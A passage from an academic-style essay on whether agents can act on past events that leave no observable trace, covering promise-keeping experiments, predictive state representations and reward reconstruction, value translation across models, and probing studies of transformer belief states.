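Dictators were much more likely to honour their own promise than somebody else's. Vanberg compared session averages with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and got $p = 0.03$. With six sessions, this is the lowest p-value the test can give, and it means the difference went the same way in every session. A promise from someone else raised the dictators' guesses from 0.62 to 0.76 but did not significantly change how often they shared ($p = 0.60$).

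The guesses in the first two rows don't differ significantly either ($p = 0.12$), although a test on six sessions can easily miss a small difference. But the difference is too small to explain the result. In one of Vanberg's regressions, an increase in the guess from 0 to 1 goes with a 43-point increase in sharing, so a gap of 0.04 would account for less than 2 of the 19 points between the two rows.

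Perhaps the dictators just liked the people they had chatted with. But those who hadn't promised shared with their chat partner 52 percent of the time and with a new recipient 54 percent of the time, so chatting alone doesn't seem to be enough. (This comparison is weaker, because students who choose not to promise may differ from those who do.)

The experiment supports the view that people care about what they did and not only about what others expect, but it doesn't show that they care about inert events. Dictators could reread their own chat while deciding, so their promise affected what they could observe. A reward that depends on the predictive state could therefore represent a concern for the promise. The researcher also had a record of every message and choice, and dictators may have thought he would disapprove more if they broke their own promise than if they ignored someone else's.

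### What the other person expects

Expectations do seem to matter in some settings. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, varied what recipients expected while keeping each one paired with the person who had made the promise. In their experiment with 280 students in Los Angeles, the dictator sent a message and the recipient decided whether to take part. A random device then determined whether the dictator could give anything. Both players learned whether the chance that the dictator could give was 5/6 or 1/6, but only the dictator learned the result before choosing how much to give. A dictator who could give therefore had the same options in both cases, but the recipient had more reason to be hopeful when the chance was 5/6.

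Dictators who had made a promise gave an average of \$7.08 with the reliable device and \$6.48 with the unreliable one ($p < 0.01$). Without a promise, the difference wasn't significant. By the time the dictator chose, the device's odds were in the past and no longer affected what the dictator could do, but they had shaped the expectations of a recipient who would soon learn how much money had arrived. The result supports the explanation based on expectations, though the effect is small. Dictators thought recipients expected about \$7.18 with the reliable device and \$1.28 with the unreliable one, so each extra dollar they thought the recipient expected raised the gift by about 10 cents. Each dictator also stated a gift for both devices, which may have encouraged some to give different answers.

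Ederer and Stremitzer suggest that people feel guilty about disappointing someone only if they made that person a promise. In the simplest version of their model, the dictator's utility is

$$U = m - \mu\gamma \max(E - g,\, 0),$$

where $m$ is the money the dictator keeps, $g$ is the gift, $E$ is what the dictator thinks the recipient expects, and $\gamma$ measures sensitivity to guilt. The number $\mu$ is 1 if the dictator made a promise and 0 otherwise. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.5$ and $E = 10$, and compare giving \$12, which leaves the dictator with \$10, with giving nothing and keeping \$14. After a promise, giving is worth 10 and keeping everything is worth $14 - 5 = 9$. Without a promise, they are worth 10 and 14. The recipient expects the same amount in both cases, but the order reverses because of something the dictator did earlier. If only the dictator remembered who had made the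 promise, this preference would need a history-dependent ranking, even though it is about other people's expectations.

The model also fits Vanberg's result, because a dictator with a new recipient has made no promise to that person. But its central claim is hard to test, since people choose whether to promise, and those who do may already be more prone to guilt.

In *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018) tried to vary promises and expectations in one experiment. They repeated Vanberg's game with 192 students in Rome, but told them after the chat that the chance of a switch was either 25 or 75 percent. Recipients who had received a promise were more hopeful when a switch was unlikely. Dictators who had promised knew this, estimating the recipients' expectations at 0.80 on average when a switch was unlikely and 0.66 when it was likely.

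This made no significant difference to whether dictators kept their own promises. They shared 51 percent of the time when recipients expected more and 58 percent when they expected less ($p = 0.35$). The evidence that people care about their own promise in particular was mixed. When a switch was likely, dictators shared 58 percent of the time with the person they had promised and 28 percent with someone who had received a promise from another person ($p = 0.03$), but this gap appeared only in the last four rounds. When a switch was unlikely, the rates were 51 and 47 percent ($p = 0.60$), although the 47 percent rate comes from only 47 decisions.

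A later experiment in Rome, with 226 students, makes Vanberg's result look less general. It used the same partner switch, but only the dictator could send a message, and the other player first had to decide whether to trust a dictator. Dictators who had made a promise shared 74 percent of the time with the person they had promised, 70 percent with someone who had received another dictator's promise ($p = 0.89$), and 59 percent with a new partner who had received no promise. This may be because Vanberg's students exchanged promises and so had an agreement to honour, whereas the promises in Rome were one-sided. A promise to a dying friend is usually one-sided too, so this experiment may be the better guide to the case of Ann and Ben.

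Both explanations can be right. *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation* reports evidence that people feel bound by a promise whatever the other person expects. It also reports evidence that people dislike disappointing others' expectations, wherever those come from, and dislike it more when their own promise created them.

### Promises that never arrive

In all of these experiments, somebody other than the dictator knew about the promise. Schwartz, Spires and Young (2018), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, varied whether the promise reached the other person. Only delivered promises mattered, which gave no support to the idea that people want their actions to match their words when nobody else knows those words. In a second experiment, some promises arrived after the other person had already decided whether to trust the sender. These promises came too late to win anyone's trust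 but still had an effect, though a smaller one, so people can't be keeping promises only as their side of a bargain.

This is the strongest evidence here against the view that people act on past events nobody else knows about. But an undelivered message is arguably not a promise. Ross, for example, thought that making a promise creates a relation to another person. The dying friend heard the agent's promise, and the agent became the only one who knew about it when the friend died. Someone might feel free to ignore a message that never arrived but still feel bound by a promise to someone who has since died.

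People also keep promises outside the laboratory when they have little to lose by breaking them. *Promises on the go* describes two field experiments with 406 students at a German cafeteria. In the first, 63 percent of those who promised to return at least half of €4 did so, even though they faced no foreseeable penalty for breaking the promise. In a control group given what the paper calls "a simple decision", only 22 percent returned money. In *Most people keep their word rather than their money* (Woike and Kanngiesser, 2019), most people still kept their word after the researchers took steps to reduce concerns about reputation and pressure to please the experimenter. These results make reputation a less likely explanation, but the people who received the promises could still expect to see them kept.

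### A lottery that is already over

Promises give people a personal reason to care about the past. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) reports fairness experiments with 702 participants that tested whether people also care about a lottery that others have lost. The participants faced choices similar to that of the mother in Machina's example, who tosses a coin once and refuses to toss it again because the first toss counts for her.

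Each participant divided ten lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families. A computer had already divided ten others, and one of the twenty tickets would win \$10 for the family that held it. Suppose the computer gave all its tickets to family A. Before the draw, the participant can equalize the families' chances by giving all ten of their tickets to family B. Now suppose the participant learns that one of their own ten tickets has won, but not which one. The computer's tickets have lost, so giving everything to B would make B certain to win. To equalize the chances now, the participant has to split the ten tickets evenly.

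The group that chose after the draw made up for the computer's division 34 percentage points less often than the group that chose before it, and split evenly 35 points more often. In later rounds, both groups chose before the draw and then got an unexpected chance to revise. The most common pattern was to make up for the computer's division at first and then switch to an even split. This pattern gives family A a 75 percent chance of winning, as judged from the start, because A wins whenever a computer ticket wins and half the time otherwise.

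The news that the computer's tickets had lost changed each family's chance of winning, and therefore the predictive state, so these participants weren't acting on an inert event when they changed their minds. Someone who always evens out the chances that are still open doesn't need to remember the losing tickets.

Some people act on the past by compensating for the computer's tickets even after these have lost. In one round the computer gave 7 tickets to A and 3 to B, and in the next it gave 2 to A and 8 to B. Once those tickets have lost, a participant has the same options in both rounds, so someone who gives A 3 tickets in the first round and 8 in the second is responding only to tickets that can no longer win. Andreoni and colleagues found that such choices were still reasonably common after the draw, even among participants who chose the same way every time. People who chose this way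 treated the lost tickets as the mother treats her first toss, but the most common response was to ignore the lost tickets and split evenly. The screen still showed the computer's division, so even here the past event had left a record.

The researchers also asked whether participants who revised their choices saw this as a mistake to prevent. About 40 percent preferred to commit in advance, and about 30 percent preferred to stay free to revise. But the preference for committing was most common among those least likely to switch, who may only have wanted to avoid entering their choice twice. Many participants also left instructions before the draw to split their tickets evenly if one of them won. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is to follow a simple rule of treating people equally at each decision. An additive Markov reward can express this rule, because following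 it only requires knowing which tickets can still win.

### What a stricter test would need

A stricter test would leave no record of the event except the participant's memory, so that no button, message log or witness could reveal it.

The story of Ann and Ben suggests a way to do this. A participant promises a partner that they will give some money to the person named on a card. The participant then draws a card in private, reads it and shuffles it back into the deck. The partner receives the promise, unlike in the experiment with undelivered messages, but never sees the card or learns who got the money.

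The experimenter doesn't have to see the card either. Suppose that 70 percent of the cards say "Ann" in one group and 30 percent in another, and that the participants don't know these figures. If a share $k$ of the participants follow the card and the others pay Ann equally often in both groups, the difference between the groups in the share of payments that go to Ann is

$$0.7k - 0.3k = 0.4k .$$

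If Ann receives 62 percent of the payments in one group and 38 percent in the other, then $k = 0.24/0.4 = 0.6$, so 60 percent of participants followed the card, though nobody could tell which ones. As in the earlier test on equivalent histories, a small bonus for paying one of the two would rule out participants who follow the card only because they are indifferent. Asking participants for predictions would identify those who suspect a hidden camera.

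Guilt would be harder to rule out. Vanberg points out that people who care about keeping their word may do so to avoid feeling guilty, and that his two explanations differ only on what causes the guilt. *Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (2025) examines self-image together with concern about how one looks to others, and self-image raises the same difficulty. If feelings count as something the participant observes, the name on the card helps predict which payment will feel bad, so the event isn't inert. The experimenter would then also have to offer participants a way to escape the guilt without keeping the promise, like the imaginary pill that creates a false memory, but no laboratory has such a thing. If feelings are part of the agent and not its environment, as Otto's notebook might be, the card test is strict enough.

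## Evidence from artificial agents whose models keep only what predicts

An engineer can build an agent whose model of the world leaves out the name on the card, which an experimenter can't erase from a participant's memory. If the agent's preference was about the name, that preference must then attach to something still in the model, or to nothing. For some small planning tasks, we can calculate what happens.

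### Rewards that predictions cannot recover

In *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, Andrea Baisero and Christopher Amato ask whether an agent whose state consists only of predictions can still represent its rewards. In their model, the reward for an action depends on the world's hidden state, and the agent observes neither. If $b_s(h)$ is the probability of hidden state $s$ after the history $h$, the expected reward for action $a$ is

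$$R(h,a) = \sum_s b_s(h)\,R(s,a).$$

The expected reward need not be a function of the predictive state, linear or not. The proof uses an environment with only one possible observation. Since the agent always sees the same thing, every test has probability 1 after every history, and the predictive state never changes. But the hidden state can change, and the expected reward with it. Suppose a button switches a light on and off behind a wall. The light starts off, and walking away gives a reward of 1 if the light is on and 0 if it is off. The agent therefore gets 1 for walking away after one press and 0 after two, though its predictions are the same in both cases. It can tell them apart only by remembering how often it pressed.

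Baisero and Amato also ask when rewards can be a weighted sum of the predictions for the core tests, as all other predictions are in the common linear form. For each test $q$, let $u_s(q)$ be the probability that the test succeeds from hidden state $s$. The agent's prediction is the average of these numbers, weighted by its beliefs:

$$p(q \mid h) = \sum_s b_s(h)\,u_s(q).$$

Let $U$ be the matrix of each core test's chance of success from each hidden state, with one row per state and one column per test. With weights $w$ on the core tests, the weighted sum of their predictions is $\sum_s b_s(h)(Uw)_s$. This equals the expected reward for $a$ after every history if $Uw = R_a$, where $R_a$ lists the rewards for $a$ in each hidden state. Such a $w$ exists if $R_a$ is a weighted sum of the columns of $U$. Two hidden states from which every test has the same chance of success have identical rows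 in $U$, so $R_a$ can be such a sum only if the reward for $a$ is the same in both states.

The condition is also necessary, but only if the beliefs the agent can reach vary enough, as they do when one history makes it certain of "Ann" and another makes it certain of "Ben". Baisero and Amato state that it is necessary whenever every hidden state is possible after some history, but that isn't quite enough. The agent that arrived too late to hear the name fails the condition, because "said Ann" and "said Ben" have identical rows but different rewards for paying Ann. Yet the agent always gives "Ann" a probability of 0.7, so a constant reward of 0.7 for paying Ann is exactly right.

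### The load that nobody sees

The main example is a task called load/unload. An agent moves left or right along a corridor of five cells. It picks up an item at the left end if it is empty and drops it at the right end if it is loaded, earning a reward of 1 each time. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between, but it cannot see whether it is carrying anything.

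The agent can still work out its load by remembering which end it visited last. If it is in the middle cell and came from the left end, it is loaded and should continue right. If it came from the right end, it is empty and should continue left. Both histories give the same predictions for every sequence of moves, so they are equivalent, but the better plan after one is the worse plan after the other. The task has the same structure as the promise to Ann or Ben. According to a comment in the task's source file, one bit of memory is enough to act optimally, and this bit is the agent's preference memory.

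There are ten hidden states, because the agent can be loaded or empty in each of five cells, but the predictive state representation needs only five core tests. Each loaded state has the same row in $U$ as the empty state in the same cell. At the left end, the true reward is 1 if the agent is empty and 0 if it is loaded, but a reward based on predictions has to use one number $x$ for both. Baisero and Amato choose the number with the smallest squared error,

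$$(1-x)^2 + x^2,$$

which is 0.5. The same happens at the right end, so the agent now gets 0.5 for every step it spends at either end.

With this reward, the best plan is to go to one end and stay there. The task has a discount factor of 0.95, so staying at an end forever appears to be worth $0.5/(1-0.95) = 10$. Shuttling back and forth appears to be worth only $0.5/(1-0.95^4) \approx 2.7$, because the agent is at an end only every fourth step. By the true rewards, shuttling is worth about 5.4 to an agent about to collect a reward, and staying put is worth at most 1.

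Baisero and Amato computed the best policy for each kind of reward and ran it for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They evaluated every episode by both kinds of reward:

| Policy | Return by the true rewards | Return by the prediction-based rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the true rewards | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Best for the prediction-based rewards | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| Random moves | 1.2 | 4.0 |

The agent that relies on predictions does worse than one that moves at random, which occasionally carries an item across. An engineer who checked only the predictive agent's own estimate would see a return of 9.1 and conclude that it was performing well.

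### How common the problem is

To find out whether load/unload is unusual, Baisero and Amato checked 63 tasks, most of them from a public collection of classic problems. Eight failed the linear condition. In each of these, the largest error in the reconstructed rewards was between 0.5 and 1.33 times the largest true reward.

They could compute optimal policies for six of the eight. The table gives the average returns by the true rewards.

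| Task | Best policy for the true rewards | Best policy for the prediction-based rewards | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| heaven/hell | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| line4-2goals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| load/unload | 4.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| paint | 3.3 | 0.0 | −4.2 |
| parr | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| stand-tiger | 49.2 | 0.0 | −122.3 |

Relying on predictions lowered the average return in five of the six tasks, though only a little in "parr". It did worse than random moves only in "load/unload". In "line4-2goals", random moves did as well as the best policy, so an error in the rewards could do no harm.

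Eight out of 63 is at best a rough guide to how often inert events matter. People designed these tasks as puzzles for planning algorithms, and may have had little reason to reward events that don't affect later observations. The linear condition can also fail when a nonlinear function of the predictions would give the right reward.

### Predicting rewards as well

Baisero and Amato repair the problem by adding predictions about rewards to the state. They combine a test $q$ with a final action $a$ and record

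$$r(qa \mid h) = p(q \mid h)\,R(hq, a),$$

the probability that the test succeeds times the expected reward for then taking the action. They also define a dummy action that always has a reward of 1, so that ordinary predictions are a special case. In the middle of the corridor, one such combination is to move left twice, see the left end and then act. Its value is 1 if the agent is empty and 0 if it is loaded, so the state now distinguishes the two. In all six tasks the repaired agent did as well as the best policy, up to random variation.

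The resulting state determines rewards as well as observations, as control theorists require of an information state. The agent still doesn't observe its rewards, since these would reveal its load and make the task easier. But the designer has to supply the reward for each hidden state when building the representation. Baisero and Amato derive their representation from a complete model that includes the load, and they leave learning the right combinations from experience to future work. So this method lets an agent keep caring about an event that doesn't affect later observations if the designer already knows which event matters.

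The idea of a state that predicts rewards is older. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, study it in tasks where the agent can see the complete state. In one task, an agent moves around a three-by-three grid and gets a reward for entering the right-hand column. The row makes no difference to any future reward, so they merge the nine cells into three states, one for each column. The merged states omit the row, which the agent can see and could use to predict what it will see next. If the designer later decided to reward the top row, no reward defined on the merged states could express this. Lehnert and Littman therefore expect such a state to transfer only to tasks in which the merged cells remain equivalent.

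### Moving a preference into a new model

An agent may also replace its model of the world after somebody has defined its preferences in terms of the old one. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a way to carry the utility function over. A map $\phi$ translates each state $s$ of the new model into a probability distribution over the states $z$ of the old one. The utility of the new state is then the average

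$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_z \phi(z \mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(z).$$

A second map translates in the other direction. De Blanc chooses the two maps so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should match the first model's direct prediction. The two models should also give the same predictions of what the agent's sensors will show. He adds up the mismatches over all states and actions, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and has a computer search for the maps with the lowest total.

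His example is a corridor where, as in load/unload, the agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. The agent wants to be at the right end, and it believes the corridor has four cells until it discovers a fifth. In the best of ten searches, the maps matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one and split the new centre cell about equally between the two old middle cells. The right end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, as one would hope.

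The total mismatch doesn't depend on the utility function, so the search does nothing to preserve a valued fact that the new model lacks. Suppose the load/unload agent adopts a model containing only the five positions, and the second map sends each old state to its position. The only remaining mismatch is in simulating how the old states change, and $\phi$ minimizes it by weighting each old state by the number of moves that lead there. Four moves lead to the left end, because the agent can move left from the end itself or from the next cell, either loaded or empty. Three of these moves leave the agent loaded and one leaves it empty, so $\phi$ gives "empty" a weight of 1/4. If an old state is worth 1 when it earns a reward and 0 otherwise, each end is now worth 0.25 and every other cell is worth 0. The agent again does best by going to one end and staying there.

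The promise case has the same problem. If the new model records who has the money but not which name the friend said, $\phi$ weights the two names equally, because the old model treats them symmetrically after the friend's death. "Ann has the money" and "Ben has the money" are then each worth 0.5. Even the agent that came late does better, because it still knows that Ann is the more likely choice.

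If the agent still remembers the name when it changes models, it can avoid this by first replacing its wish to keep the promise with a wish that Ann get the money. The new model can express that wish because the name is now part of the utility function. This works because the friend's choice is final. The load/unload agent can't do the same, because its load changes with every trip and the agent has to keep track of those changes.

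de Blanc also considers defining utility over what the agent perceives, since the possible sequences of perceptions stay the same when the model changes. An agent that kept its complete record could then keep its promise under any model, because it heard the name. He finds this approach unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for that. A utility over perceptions could penalize the risk of a leak in the sealed cave, but it could not register whether the animals had died.

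### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth describes a similar difficulty for an AI system that tries to help a person. He models the person as maximizing expected utility, where the utility depends on variables in the person's own model of the world. People infer most of these variables and never observe them. For example, you may want someone who went missing ten years ago to have had a happy life, though you will never find out whether they did.

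An AI system whose model of the world differs from a person's may make wrong predictions if it plans with the person's model, but its own model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person values. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

A model that keeps only what predicts would leave out the name that the dying friend said, just as it would leave out a ghost, even though the friend really said the name. Wentworth suggests that the concept "tree" corresponds to something in the world because it picks out a pattern with predictive power: examining one tree tells you about others. The concept of saying a name also has predictive power, since people say names all the time, but knowing which name this friend said doesn't help predict anything observed later. An AI system could therefore fully understand what the person cares about and still lack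 the one fact it needs, which is the name itself.

In Wentworth's set-up, the model works out a variable only when a question requires it. So the AI system could add a variable for the friend's word when the person mentions the promise. But if the system no longer has any record of the conversation, it can only assign probabilities to the variable's possible values, like the agent that came late.

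Asking the person to judge results may not help either. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include mass graves but misses a genocide that the pictures don't show. The system may conclude that people object only to genocides that appear in the news. A photograph of Ann with the money also looks the same whichever name the friend said. If the person judging the photographs wasn't there when the friend spoke, the judgement can't depend on the name, and a system that learns from such judgements will not learn to keep the promise.

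A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* argues against imposing a general rule for translating values between models. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and the commenter says the AI system should learn how they would want to handle such discoveries. This approach rightly treats the two examples differently. People who learn that there are no ghosts have a reason to stop worrying about whether ghosts are happy, but learning that nobody can now find out what the friend said is no reason to forget the promise.

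### What trained networks represent

Engineers today rarely construct predictive states by hand. They train neural networks, and researchers then try to find out what the networks represent. Most of this research is on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each position.

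*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a small transformer on symbols from a process with three hidden states. As an ideal observer reads the symbols, its probabilities for the three states trace out a fractal. A linear projection of the network's activations closely matched this fractal. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports similar results for transformers and for LSTMs, an older kind of network that carries a memory from step to step. Some processes can be described in fewer dimensions with the mathematics of quantum theory, and for these the networks' activations followed the quantum description.

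Large language models do something similar with processes that first appear in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-source models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial processes, chosen partly because the models could predict them well. A linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of activations, recovered the ideal observer's probabilities with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Probes for randomly shuffled probabilities failed. The models also seem to use this information, because replacing it with unrelated values made their predictions much worse. Even without this change, the models' predictions were imperfect, and those of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as good as forecasts from the last three to five letters.

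### Whether networks also keep useless facts

A linear probe can show that the activations contain the predictive state, but not that they contain nothing else. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes that predicting the next symbol doesn't require every fact in the context, but that doesn't show whether a trained network discards the facts it doesn't need.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) found signs that a network can learn to keep only the information that helps predict the future. The researchers trained transformers on random walks across a grid. For one kind of walker, three positions on the grid give the same probabilities for the next step but different probabilities for later steps, and the network's activations still distinguish them. The exact order of the earlier moves makes no difference to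 the future, and the network's first attention module, which combines information from different points in the sequence, discards it. Both results are what one would expect from a network that approximates the minimal predictive state.

One mathematical result, however, seems to suggest that language models keep details whether or not they help with prediction. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) studies the map from prompts to a language model's activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarizes the theorem as saying that if a designer picks the starting parameters at random in the usual way, then almost surely no two prompts produce the same activations at the last position. The 2026 paper also sketches an extension to the model's output probabilities. Two transcripts that differ only in whether the friend said "Ann"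 or "Ben" would then lead to different activations, and even to slightly different predictions, whether or not the name was useful.

The theorem concerns exact real numbers, but computers round them. Balcells and colleagues' main model has 4,096 activations at each position and accepts up to 262,144 tokens (words or parts of words). If each activation takes 16 bits, the last position can hold at most 65,536 bits. Telling apart all prompts of the maximum length would take 262,144 bits even if they used only two different tokens, so some long prompts must share the same rounded activations.

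A difference can also survive without being useful. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the activations at all positions together uniquely determine the input text, but that computing the text from them efficiently is difficult. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network itself can read the name from a tiny difference in its activations. It is therefore compatible with the experiment on random walks, where the order of the moves may have survived only as a difference too small for the network to use.

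A network may also keep the name because the name does predict something. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that responded to each other. The networks represented beliefs about each agent in a separate part of their activations, and linear probes recovered these beliefs with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the beliefs about one agent with beliefs from a different history, the predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to what the new beliefs implied, though this didn't work for every process they tried.

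A language model also learns from records of what people do, so it models something closer to the joint process than to the environment channel. Suppose it reads many stories like that of Ann and Ben in which people keep 90 percent of their promises. Before the payment, the name then reduces uncertainty about who gets the money by about 0.46 bits, so keeping the name improves the model's predictions. Baltieri and colleagues therefore advise researchers to ask which process a learned state describes before they interpret it. A name found in an agent's activations might be there only because it helps predict what the agent will do. A model could also predict that people keep their promises without caring whether they do.

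None of these experiments rewarded a network for using a fact that didn't help it predict anything. They therefore show which facts networks keep when only prediction is rewarded, but not whether training an agent to keep promises would make it retain the name.

### Rereading and compressing

An agent doesn't need to carry the name in its current state if it can look it up again. A transformer stores information about each earlier token and can consult all of it at every step. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) studied shallow transformers on a task involving numbers and found that they recomputed the answer from the context at each step instead of keeping a running total. When the researchers substituted the hidden states that would have carried that total, the networks' behaviour still matched the original about 95 percent of the time. *Constrained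 belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that attention changes how beliefs are updated even in networks that do track an ideal observer's beliefs.

So a transformer that seems to have dropped the name from its current activations may still pay the right person, if the name is in its context and something in its training makes it retrieve the name. The drawback is that the stored information grows in proportion to the length of the context, as *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) notes.

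A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, carries a memory of fixed size and updates it with each new symbol. It can't go back to earlier text, so its memory must already hold whatever it will need later. *An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) cites a proof that such a network can recall inputs from the distant past without error only if its memory grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. This doesn't rule out remembering one important name, which takes very little room. But if the name won't help predict later text, a network with limited memory that is trained only to predict does best to use that room for something that will.

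Some systems combine the two approaches. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* gives a language model a limited window of recent or retrieved text and a learned state that it carries forward. A fact that has left the window can still influence later output through the carried state, but whether the state keeps it depends on what the training rewards. If the agent hears the friend's choice and then reads more text than its window can hold, it can keep its promise only if the name is in the carried state or in a note it can retrieve.
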